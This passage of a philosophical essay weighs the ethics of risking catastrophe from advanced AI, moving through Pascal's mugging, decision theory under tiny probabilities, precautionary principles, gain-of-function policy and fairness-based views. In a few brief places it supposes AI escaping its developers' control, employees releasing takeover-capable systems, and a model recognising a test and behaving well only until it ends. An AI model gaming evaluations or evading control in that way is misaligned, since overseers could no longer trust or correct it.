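In another version, the mugger threatens to torture a vast number of simulated people unless he gets the wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that a victim can deal with this by resolving in advance to ignore all blackmail. This doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward.

The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, without appealing to magic. He argues that humanity's future may be immense and that any everyday act has some infinitesimal chance of affecting it. Because these huge stakes come from plausible facts about the future, Baumann's advice to distrust large promises does not help. A more promising reply is that refusing to buy the pint also has an infinitesimal chance of saving humanity. The two chances cancel out unless there is some reason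 to think one is larger.

Some arguments about AI are close to this kind of mugging. If a project lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation on Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, although nobody could tell whether it had any effect. The ordinary case for worrying about AI is different because its defenders do not think the probability is tiny. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Someone who rejects that estimate should argue against it directly, because comparing the case to a mugging does not show that the probability is wrong.

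### A proof that every theory has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that keeping expected value for ordinary risks but dropping it for minute ones has a drawback. In their opening example, God gives a person on their deathbed a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers the person a series of trades.

1. The first trade replaces the ticket with one for ten years, which works with a probability of 99.9%. Accepting seems sensible, since the reward is ten times as large and the extra risk is very small.
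2. The next ticket is for 100 years and works with a probability of 99.9% of 99.9%, or about 99.8%. The same reason for accepting applies.
3. Each later trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 1,000 trades the ticket has about a 37% chance of working.
4. After 50,000 trades the ticket is for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹. The person has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

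Anyone willing to compare the tickets can respond to this result in only three ways. The first is to accept every trade and agree that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that recommends this *reckless*, because it means giving up any sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. The second is to refuse one of the trades. A theory that permits this is *timid*, because it allows someone to pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third is to judge each ticket better than the one before it but deny that the last is better than the first. This gives up *transitivity*, which requires someone who ranks tea above coffee, and coffee above water, to rank tea above water.

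In everyday life, both timidity and recklessness look foolish. Francis's *Summary* gives the example of someone who runs out of toilet paper because they won't risk being killed by a car on the way to the shops. The opposite extreme is someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because they might win the lottery the next day.

Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. A theory can avoid this by setting an upper limit on value, so that additional happy years eventually add almost nothing, but it is then timid. The corresponding limit on bad outcomes is more disturbing. As the total harm approaches the limit, additional deaths hardly count, so the theory implies that we should accept a vastly larger disaster in exchange for a very slightly lower chance of one. Few people who worry about extinction would want to reason like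 this. Giving up transitivity is no easier, since a person with circular preferences may pay for a series of trades and end up with the ticket they started with.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to the deathbed example by arguing that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge. People managed without it for most of history and can set it aside when it gives absurd results. This is a reasonable attitude towards the devil's tickets, but it does not solve the problem, because the proof applies to anyone who ranks the tickets, even without calculating. And if decision theory fails whenever values are huge, it may be least reliable for extinction, where its users most want guidance.

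### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to resist the mugger is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and Petra Kosonen examines several versions of it in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, her 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis. It matches how people behave, since they ignore the chance of being hit by a meteorite when they plan their day. The rule is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because at some point in the series of trades the next ticket's probability falls below the cut-off and the person refuses it, however large the prize.

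Häggström's one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would be ignored under a cut-off of one in 100,000, but would count as 8,000 expected deaths under a cut-off of one in a billion. No fact about the world seems to favour either number, so someone has to choose. A person may choose a cut-off for their own life, but a company that chooses one for everybody is deciding the disputed moral question for them.

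A harder problem is that the rule's result depends on how people describe the danger. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing human extinction, and an analyst divides this into a million detailed scenarios, each with a one-in-a-billion chance. Applying the cut-off to each scenario separately would remove the whole danger from the calculation. The analyst would have to group the scenarios first, and the rule doesn't specify how.

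The same difficulty arises with repeated decisions. If developers around the world take 10,000 decisions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the combined risk is about 1% a year. A developer who ignores the risk of each decision will never notice the total. To avoid this, the cut-off would have to apply to the whole series of decisions, including those of other companies, and developers would then still have to consider small risks.

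Finally, someone who ignores a risk completely has no reason to avoid it, even when avoiding it requires no sacrifice. Suppose two versions of a model are equally useful and cost the same, but one has an additional chance of killing everyone, just below the cut-off. Any sensible person would choose the safer version. A defender of the cut-off can use the ignored probabilities to break ties, but only by conceding that they matter.

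Hayden Wilkinson draws the opposite lesson from such problems in his paper *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the willingness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Wilkinson accepts that this seems wrong, but argues that rejecting it has stranger results. One way to avoid fanaticism is to let each additional good count for less as the total grows, so that the total value approaches a limit. A person's choice today may then depend on how much happiness there was in ancient Egypt, which the person cannot change, because that affects how close the total is to the limit. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable, because nobody can satisfy them in full without giving up other very plausible principles, such as the rule that preferences must not run in a circle.

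These arguments are strong against the view that some alternative to expected value avoids serious problems, but they are a weaker reason to pay the mugger. If every consistent theory has some absurd result, a person may reasonably be more confident that the mugger should get nothing than that ancient Egypt is irrelevant. Häggström thinks that 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he does not call the risk impermissible on that basis alone, because the problems of tiny probabilities remain unsolved.

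### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak departs from expected value in another way. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about the spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as their average. Someone might prefer a certain £1 million to an even chance of £3 million or nothing because they care more about the worst case, and not only because the later millions would be less useful to them.

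Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement on it. It multiplies that improvement by a function *r* of the probability of getting it. For a gamble with one good and one bad outcome,

REU = u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

where *u* is the value of an outcome and *p* is the probability of the good one. If r(p) equals *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a function that gives lower numbers, such as *p* squared.

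If a model has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the probability of the good outcome is 0.99. Squaring that gives 0.9801, so the catastrophe gets a decision weight of 1 − 0.9801, or about 2%. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the good outcome gets a weight of 81% and the catastrophe gets 19%. The table also shows how large the gain from success must be, as a share of the loss in a catastrophe, for the gamble to be better than doing nothing.

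| Chance of catastrophe | Weight with r(p) = p² | Gain needed, expected value | Gain needed, risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About two in a million | 0.0001% of the loss | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 19% | 11.1% | 23.5% |

Caution of this strength roughly doubles the weight of a catastrophe. That would change the decision when gains and losses are fairly close, but a developer who expects benefits many times larger than the losses would go ahead under either rule. The function has a much greater effect on small chances of a very good outcome, since a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion. But a mugger could still make up for that low weight by promising more, unless there is an upper limit on value.

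Critics object that someone who follows Buchak's theory may plan to accept a later gamble and then refuse it when the time comes, even though they have learned nothing unexpected in between. Another problem is that people's attitudes to risk differ, and a company that takes a gamble for everyone has to choose one risk function for billions of people.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that risk aversion can count against protecting humanity from extinction. A long future might contain vast happiness, but it might also contain vast misery. Both require humanity to survive, so efforts to prevent extinction make both more likely. If the miserable future is the worst possibility, a risk-averse person gives it extra weight.

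Suppose that survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future with a value of +1 and a 30% chance of leading to one with a value of −1, while extinction has a value of 0. The expected value of survival is 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4, so survival is better. With Buchak's formula and the squared weighting, the value of survival is −1 + 0.49 × 2, or −0.02, so extinction ranks slightly higher. In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew directs the argument at longtermists, who might have to hasten extinction if they combined their values with a risk-averse decision theory. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the values or the theory, and Pettigrew does not say which to reject.

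The result depends on a substantial chance of a future as bad as the good one is good, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance. The result also does not imply that developers may be careless about AI, because some AI catastrophes would leave people alive under a system they could not control, which could itself produce a long and miserable future. Knutsson's more moderate conclusion is easier to accept. He would generally limit efforts to prevent extinction to those that do not also increase the risk of vast suffering, and he suggests that measures to prevent conflicts might reduce both risks.

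### Large stakes on the other side

A calculation that includes the worst outcomes must also include the best ones. Advanced AI might cure diseases, raise living standards and prevent other disasters. If it greatly lowered death rates, people alive today would gain a great deal, even without counting future generations. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. He was surprised to find that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

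Counting future people can also strengthen the case for building AI. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction but would remove a 2% chance of extinction from pandemics and nuclear war. Building it would raise the chance of survival. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would be at stake whether or not AI was built, so their number would not determine which choice was better. That would depend on whether the 1% and 2% estimates were right, and whether there was a safer way to reduce the other dangers.

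If a delay would only postpone the benefits of advanced AI, counting future people favours waiting. Bostrom assumes that humanity has a billion years ahead, of which ten years are one part in 100 million. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness should therefore accept a ten-year delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million, as long as nothing else goes wrong during the wait. Someone who counts only living people would have to give the delay more weight, because many of those people would die during it.

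This reasoning assumes that human extinction would leave the future empty. If AI systems can be happy, a future without people might still contain an enormous amount of happiness. Someone who wants to maximize total happiness, no matter whose it is, might then see human extinction as a much smaller loss.

### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, believes this way of thinking is already dangerous. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) criticises total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing. The theory gives no preference to human beings, so if AI systems became sentient and could turn electricity into more happiness than people can, it would favour giving them the resources. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that considers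 a compromise in which such systems receive 99.99% of resources and people the rest. He takes even this compromise as evidence of utilitarian priorities.

Hendrycks's argument assumes only that some people at an AI company think a risk of extinction is worth taking for the sake of an immense future, not that they want people to die. He imagines a case in which the public votes to keep people in control of society, but some employees release AI systems capable of taking over because they believe that systems with utilitarian values would govern better. He wants the US government to treat utilitarian influence in the industry as a severe insider threat.

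As evidence that such views are common, Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. He also points out that several senior people at the companies have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that he regards as close to utilitarianism. This is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and links to a movement do not show what somebody believes, let alone that the belief has affected a decision. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction.

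The best reply is that utilitarians have very strong reasons to fear the kind of catastrophe that most safety researchers worry about. An AI that escaped its developers' control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and there is no reason to expect these to include anyone's happiness, including its own or other machines'. It might feel nothing. By utilitarian standards, such an AI could destroy nearly everything of value, which helps to explain why many effective altruists prioritize preventing extinction. The unpopularity of a conclusion also doesn't refute the principle behind it. Impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing would have condemned slavery even when slave owners found that conclusion absurd.

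Hendrycks proposes replacing impartiality with Eigenism, a theory in which concern for others depends on how closely connected they are to oneself. Under this theory, humanity doesn't have to make way for happier machines, but the theory has troubling implications for how people weigh one another's interests. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* asks whether a person can really matter to themselves 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger does. A theory with weights close to that would be a poor guide for a company whose product could kill people in every country.

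The reply that appeals to uncontrolled AI does not cover the situation Hendrycks fears most, in which developers succeed in giving an AI utilitarian values and it is capable of great happiness. A utilitarian might then have to accept that AI should replace people. But that conclusion depends on counting machine happiness equally with human happiness, which the expected-value rule does not require. A developer could count only human lives, multiply every probability by the number of people at risk, and never have a reason to trade human survival for machine happiness.

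## The view that caution comes first and developers must prove safety

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that advanced AI will cause harm, so developers can't reliably calculate the expected harm by multiplying that probability by the number of people at risk. Defenders of precaution treat this ignorance as a reason to hold back. They think the burden of proof should fall on the people creating the danger, who should have to show that it is acceptably small.

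In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the principle behind this view, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI poses today. He takes no position on how likely doomsday is. He objects that the editors dismissed a warning from leading researchers even though the editors lacked the expertise to show that the danger was improbable enough to ignore.

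### Unequal errors and the burden of proof

Anyone who judges a danger can either raise a false alarm or miss something real. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions do not try equally hard to avoid both mistakes. A hospital emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court places the burden of proof on the prosecution, even though this lets some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

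The worse one mistake is compared with the other, the heavier the burden of proof on the action that risks it. Suppose that missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as keeping a healthy patient in for tests. The doctor should keep in anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

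The same reasoning applies to a dangerous project. Let *L* be the loss if people go ahead and disaster follows, *B* the benefit they lose by holding back from a project that would have been safe, and *p* the probability of disaster. Going ahead is better only if

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the probability of disaster must be below 1% for the risk to be worth taking. If the loss is 999,999 times the benefit, the probability must be below one in a million. Price concludes that setting aside the fear of an AI catastrophe requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously. He thinks anyone who finds this unfair has misunderstood risk management.

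Defenders of expected value can accept all of this, since the formula is an expected-value calculation. Price's principle also concerns only when to take a danger seriously. A company could take a danger seriously, study it for a year and still start its training run. The view that developers must prove safety needs a further claim about what they may do when nobody can estimate *p*.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody currently knows how to ensure that an AI as capable as people would behave as its developers intend, and that we should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. If the whole world could act together, he writes, it could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an AGI that nobody controls.

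Environmental policy already contains a weak and a strong form of this idea. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This allows a government to act before it has proof of harm. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, so a developer would have to wait until it had some proof of safety.

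### Three precautionary rules and one training run

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to make the principle more exact. Their versions are easiest to compare when applied to the same decision. Suppose a company is about to start its largest training run yet. Its staff can describe how the model might escape their control, but nobody can estimate how likely that is. The company can start now, wait for better safeguards or give up the project.

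In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed maximin would never fly to a friend's wedding, because dying in a crash is worse than missing the party. Gardiner therefore restricts it to decisions that meet four conditions, the first three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

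- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The training run meets the condition about probabilities by assumption, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. Whether extinction is a realistic outcome depends on technical evidence, such as how capable the model is likely to be. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person may not care much about getting better AI a few years sooner, but someone dying of a disease the model might help cure cares a great deal. Maximin supports waiting only if the company can justifiably treat that patient's possible gain as minor. It also favors neither option if waiting could end in extinction too, for instance because a less careful rival would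 start the same run.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), gives a method for constructing precautionary rules. A rule must state how serious the harm must be, how much evidence for it is required, and what precaution should follow. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it does not also condemn it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

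A rule against anything that could plausibly kill a million people would forbid the company's training run. But if the model could plausibly have prevented a million deaths, the rule would also forbid a long delay, so it fails the consistency test. If the company raises the threshold to human extinction, the rule forbids the run and allows the delay, unless the delay could plausibly cause extinction too. The efficiency test would then favour a smaller run, or one on isolated computers, if either removed the danger with fewer drawbacks. This answer is clear, but it depends on the company's decision to consider only extinction, which a patient who would die during the delay could reasonably question.

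The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong precautionary rules, but *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007) defends one for disasters. He wants regulators to consider the expected harm from a catastrophe even when it is very unlikely, and to pay extra to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. If they cannot assign probabilities, they should compare the worst outcome of each option and ask how much they would lose by ruling out the worst of these outcomes. They should also prefer cheap measures and count any new dangers that a precaution creates.

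Under Sunstein's rule, the company should wait six months for better monitoring if the delay costs a few billion dollars and makes the run much safer, because the possible disaster is enormous by comparison. A permanent ban would sacrifice far more, including any medical advances that depended on the project, so his rule supports it less strongly. Gardiner's rule would support a permanent ban as long as his four conditions held, however much money it cost.

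None of the three requires the developer to answer every imaginable fear. Under Gardiner's and Steel's rules, critics must show that the catastrophe is realistic or that there is a plausible way for it to happen before the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. This is more reasonable than demanding proof from developers before anyone has given a reason to suspect danger.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

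Sunstein's main objection to strong precautionary rules is that they forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, and the pollution will kill people. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both. Likewise, a training run might produce an AI that nobody can control, but cancelling the run might leave people without a tool they need in a pandemic.

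Steel's consistency test was designed for this problem and handles it well when only one option threatens the harm named in the rule. When both do, people have to compare how likely and how bad the two dangers are, which they hoped to avoid by using a precautionary rule.

Price considers a related objection, a form of Pascal's mugging in which anyone could block a project by describing a big enough disaster. He concedes that the point is reasonable and answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. That reply deals with a crank who predicts that a new bridge will destroy the world, but it is less decisive about AI because, as Price acknowledges, major figures are on both sides.

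### The benefits that people would lose

Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to overcome human limits, proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. They should rely on science instead of public fears, count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and consider restrictions only if a harm is severe and significantly probable. He argues that nobody properly understood the most useful inventions when they first appeared, so a society that had demanded proof of safety each time might have gone without many of them.

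More is right that a ban can do harm, and that this harm is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom an uninvented drug would have saved. But a precautionary rule can count the lost benefit. It is the *B* in the formula above, and a larger *B* raises the probability of disaster that people should tolerate. More's main disagreement with Price is over improbable harms. More wants a significant probability of harm before he will consider a restriction, while Price would accept a lower probability as the possible harm grows.

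More's principle works best when people can correct their mistakes. If a new medicine turns out to be dangerous, doctors can stop prescribing it, and they will have learned something from trying it. Bengio replies that doubling everyone's life expectancy is not worth much if it comes with a risk that everyone will die. He would prefer to find the cure for cancer a bit later and use the time for safety research. His argument is persuasive if the risk is substantial and the delay is short, but much weaker if the risk is minute or the delay lasts for decades. We cannot use the precautionary principle to determine which of these situations we face.

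### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Critics also object that developers cannot prove a model will never do something terrible, only that it has not done so yet.

Almost nothing can be proven with certainty, and institutions manage without such proof. A prosecutor only has to remove reasonable doubt. American law requires a drug company to test a new medicine for safety before selling it, although no trial can rule out every rare side effect. A regulator could similarly ask an AI developer for strong evidence that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated level.

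The acceptable level of risk would have to be very low, and that is hard to demonstrate. Testing alone could support a failure rate below one in a million only after about three million tests without a failure, and if the failure would be a catastrophe, even one during testing is unacceptable. The developer would therefore need a reason to think that the catastrophe cannot happen. It may have one for a weak model, but for the most capable models it would have to rely on arguments about control and alignment, and nobody yet knows how to make those strong enough to support a figure like one in a million.

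A demand for proof would then amount to a ban on such models until the science improves. Some defenders of precaution would welcome that, and their position is coherent. But they should argue for the ban openly, because a developer told only to prove safety may reasonably ask what evidence would be enough.

### How biologists paused their own research

Scientists have stopped promising research as a precaution before. In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried about experiments that would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give them genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Nobody could rule out that the altered bacteria would harm people, though there was no proof that they would.

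In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed special facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed on hold.

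In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved much less dangerous than biologists had feared. NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research.

The biologists at Asilomar resumed their research without proof of safety, once they had a plan for learning about the danger while containing it. AI companies say they are doing the same. But biologists could give altered bacteria to mice and see whether the mice fell ill. A test of an AI model would be less conclusive if the model recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. The scientists at Asilomar also decided largely among themselves, although people living near their laboratories would have shared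 the danger.

### The long dispute over gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other infectious agents in ways that may make them deadlier or easier to spread. Scientists do it to predict how a virus might evolve and to design vaccines in advance. In 2011, researchers announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Kate Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that scientists working on the virus then halted their work voluntarily. They resumed in early 2013.

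The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier in mammals or more transmissible through the air. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop, but soon exempted several projects.

The pause ended after three years, in December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding which experiments to fund. A panel would review each proposal and ask, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Two members of a scientists' group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought the principles were reasonable but the review could be stronger. As at Asilomar, the work resumed although nobody had proved it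 safe.

The rules have since changed twice. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes a policy that required special reviews for a wider range of studies. NIH planned to apply it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered a halt to dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a stricter policy. The University of Maine told its researchers that, under NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), the agency would end support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest at least until the new policy took effect. According to Reason (2025), the White House then missed its deadline for writing that policy.

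The policy finally appeared on 20 July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening the effect of a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen.

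The policy also comes close to placing the burden of proof on researchers. They must state in writing whether their project could produce one of the seven outcomes. If it could, they must assess its risks and benefits and plan how to prevent the outcome. An independent body must then review the project to ensure that it falls outside the ban. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their project could not produce any of the outcomes. If a funded project unexpectedly enters the banned category, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

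Researchers do not have to prove that their work could never cause serious harm, because the policy excludes outcomes that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This is practical, but it conflicts with Price's principle. The policy counts both a surge in hospital admissions and the uncontrolled spread of a disease as serious harm and sets the same standard of likelihood for each. On Price's view, an outcome that experts consider highly unlikely could still be too likely if it might kill millions of people.

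Critics of the policy make much the same case as More. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent or treat illness. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, warns in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively.

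The suspended projects partly support the critics. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps such projects on hold until the agency has issued detailed requirements and the government has set up the review body. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, a deadline of 17 November 2026, but another gives them 180. A summary that the law firm Jones Day (2026) published on 17 November mentions no guidance. Projects that stopped in 2025 have waited well over a year, partly because officials were slow to write the rules for restarting them.

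The ban also covers only research that receives federal money. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would require new legislation. Private companies pay for most of the work on the largest AI models, so a government could not pause that work by withholding grants. It would need a law allowing it to stop privately funded training runs.

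## The view that those put at risk must consent or be treated fairly

Some philosophers think it can be wrong to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it, or who share the danger while others keep most of the profit, even when the total benefit is larger than the expected harm. A company could do both while obeying every precautionary rule, if it never asked the billions of strangers its project puts at risk and kept most of the profit for itself. On this view, a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run has to ask who bears the danger, who gains, and whether the people at risk have agreed.

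### Why a large total benefit may not be enough

Hansson imagines a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one repairman is available. If the manager sends him in, he will fix the leak but then has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the manager lets the gas out into the open instead, the repairman is safe, but each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying from the fumes. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas escapes, so under the expected-value rule the manager should send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse, because sending the repairman in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

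Not everyone will agree, since about ten neighbours would probably die in his place. Hansson's other example is easier to accept. A polluting factory in Sweden brings the country economic benefits that outweigh the harm from its fumes, but the people who live next to it bear all the health risk and get only a small share of the money. The factory passes a standard risk analysis, which adds up the benefits and harms to everyone. With that method, a large enough gain for one person can justify any harm to another.

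A theory of rights gives each person a claim that other people's gains cannot simply outweigh, but this claim is hard to apply to risk. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm would itself violate the right. If every chance does, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. The alternative is that only chances above some limit violate the right, but a theory of rights has no obvious way to set that limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick doubted that a tradition which forbids stealing even a penny could consistently ignore small probabilities.

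Requiring everyone's permission does not help either. Neighbours could veto each other's cars and coal fires, resulting in what Hansson calls a "society of stalemates".

### Hansson's fairness criterion

Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. To work out when they can, he tries a series of rules and fixes the flaws in each.

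1. A person may be exposed to a risk only if she gets a greater benefit from it herself. This would stop nearly all traffic, because she gains nothing from most strangers' driving.
2. People may also expose one another to the same risk if the arrangement benefits each of them. Now everyone may drive. But suppose she lives beside a factory whose product she never uses, while someone far away lives beside the factory that makes something she does use. The rule does not let them exchange these different risks.
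3. People may exchange different risks through a social system that works to each person's advantage. This allows both factories. It also allows a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another lives in safety and comfort.
4. The system must also be equitable, so that each person gets a fair share of its advantages.

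Hansson offers the last rule as a preliminary answer that needs more detail. Under this rule, a company must justify exposing each particular person to a risk. Showing that the risk is small compared with the total benefit is not enough.

Drivers expose one another to risk, but a farmer in Kenya who has never used a chatbot cannot expose an AI company to anything like the danger it may pose to her. A defender of the company could reply that she already benefits from medicines and crops that other people developed at some risk to third parties, and that AI research is part of the same long series of exchanges. This reply is reasonable for ordinary accidents. However, people tolerate such exchanges because later benefits make up for the risks they bear today, and extinction would prevent her from ever receiving those benefits.

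Under Hansson's rule, the system must also work to each person's advantage. Suppose success would add five healthy years to everyone's life, but the project carries a 10% chance of killing everyone now. A woman of 80 who expects to live eight more years would have a 90% chance of living 13, an average of 11.7, so she gains 3.7 years. A woman of 20 who expects 60 more years would have a 90% chance of living 65, an average of 58.5, so she loses 1.5. Together they gain 2.2 years, so the project passes the expected-value rule. It fails Hansson's rule because the older woman's gain cannot cancel the younger woman's loss. If the chance of extinction were 1%, both would gain.

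A company might answer that the younger woman still benefits from modern technology as a whole, even if she loses from this one project. Hansson's rule applies to the whole system of risk-taking, but he does not say how much that system includes. If it includes all technology, almost any project could pass, since most people are much better off with technology than without it. The rule is useful only if a project as large and dangerous as advanced AI must meet it on its own, or at least must not leave anyone worse off than a safer version of the same system would.

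The case for AI research is weakest on fairness. Everyone would share the danger of extinction equally, but investors and employees are likely to receive far more of the profit than a farmer in a poor country. A government could make the terms fairer by taxing the profits or guaranteeing poor countries cheap access to new medicines. It would need to do this before a dangerous training run, and the farmer currently has no such guarantee.

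Hansson also thinks it matters who takes a risk and why, so risking somebody else's life to earn a fortune is different from risking one's own. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind know about the danger of extinction from AI. According to the magazine Down To Earth, they ranked it alongside pandemics and nuclear war in 2023. They would also die in such a catastrophe, which suggests that they sincerely expect to avoid one but does not give them permission to risk other people's lives.

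### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a related theory called contractualism, which holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this rules out adding up small benefits to many people. If a doctor can either save Ann's life or prevent any number of mild headaches, she should save Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as Ann's.

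Contractualists disagree about how to judge a policy when nobody knows who will be harmed. Some judge it *ex ante*, by the prospects it gives each person before the outcome is known, and others *ex post*, by the complaints people will have afterwards. Scanlon first took the *ex post* view but later changed his position, crediting Johann Frick's work.

Frick's main example, from *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), concerns a million children who will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the other children.

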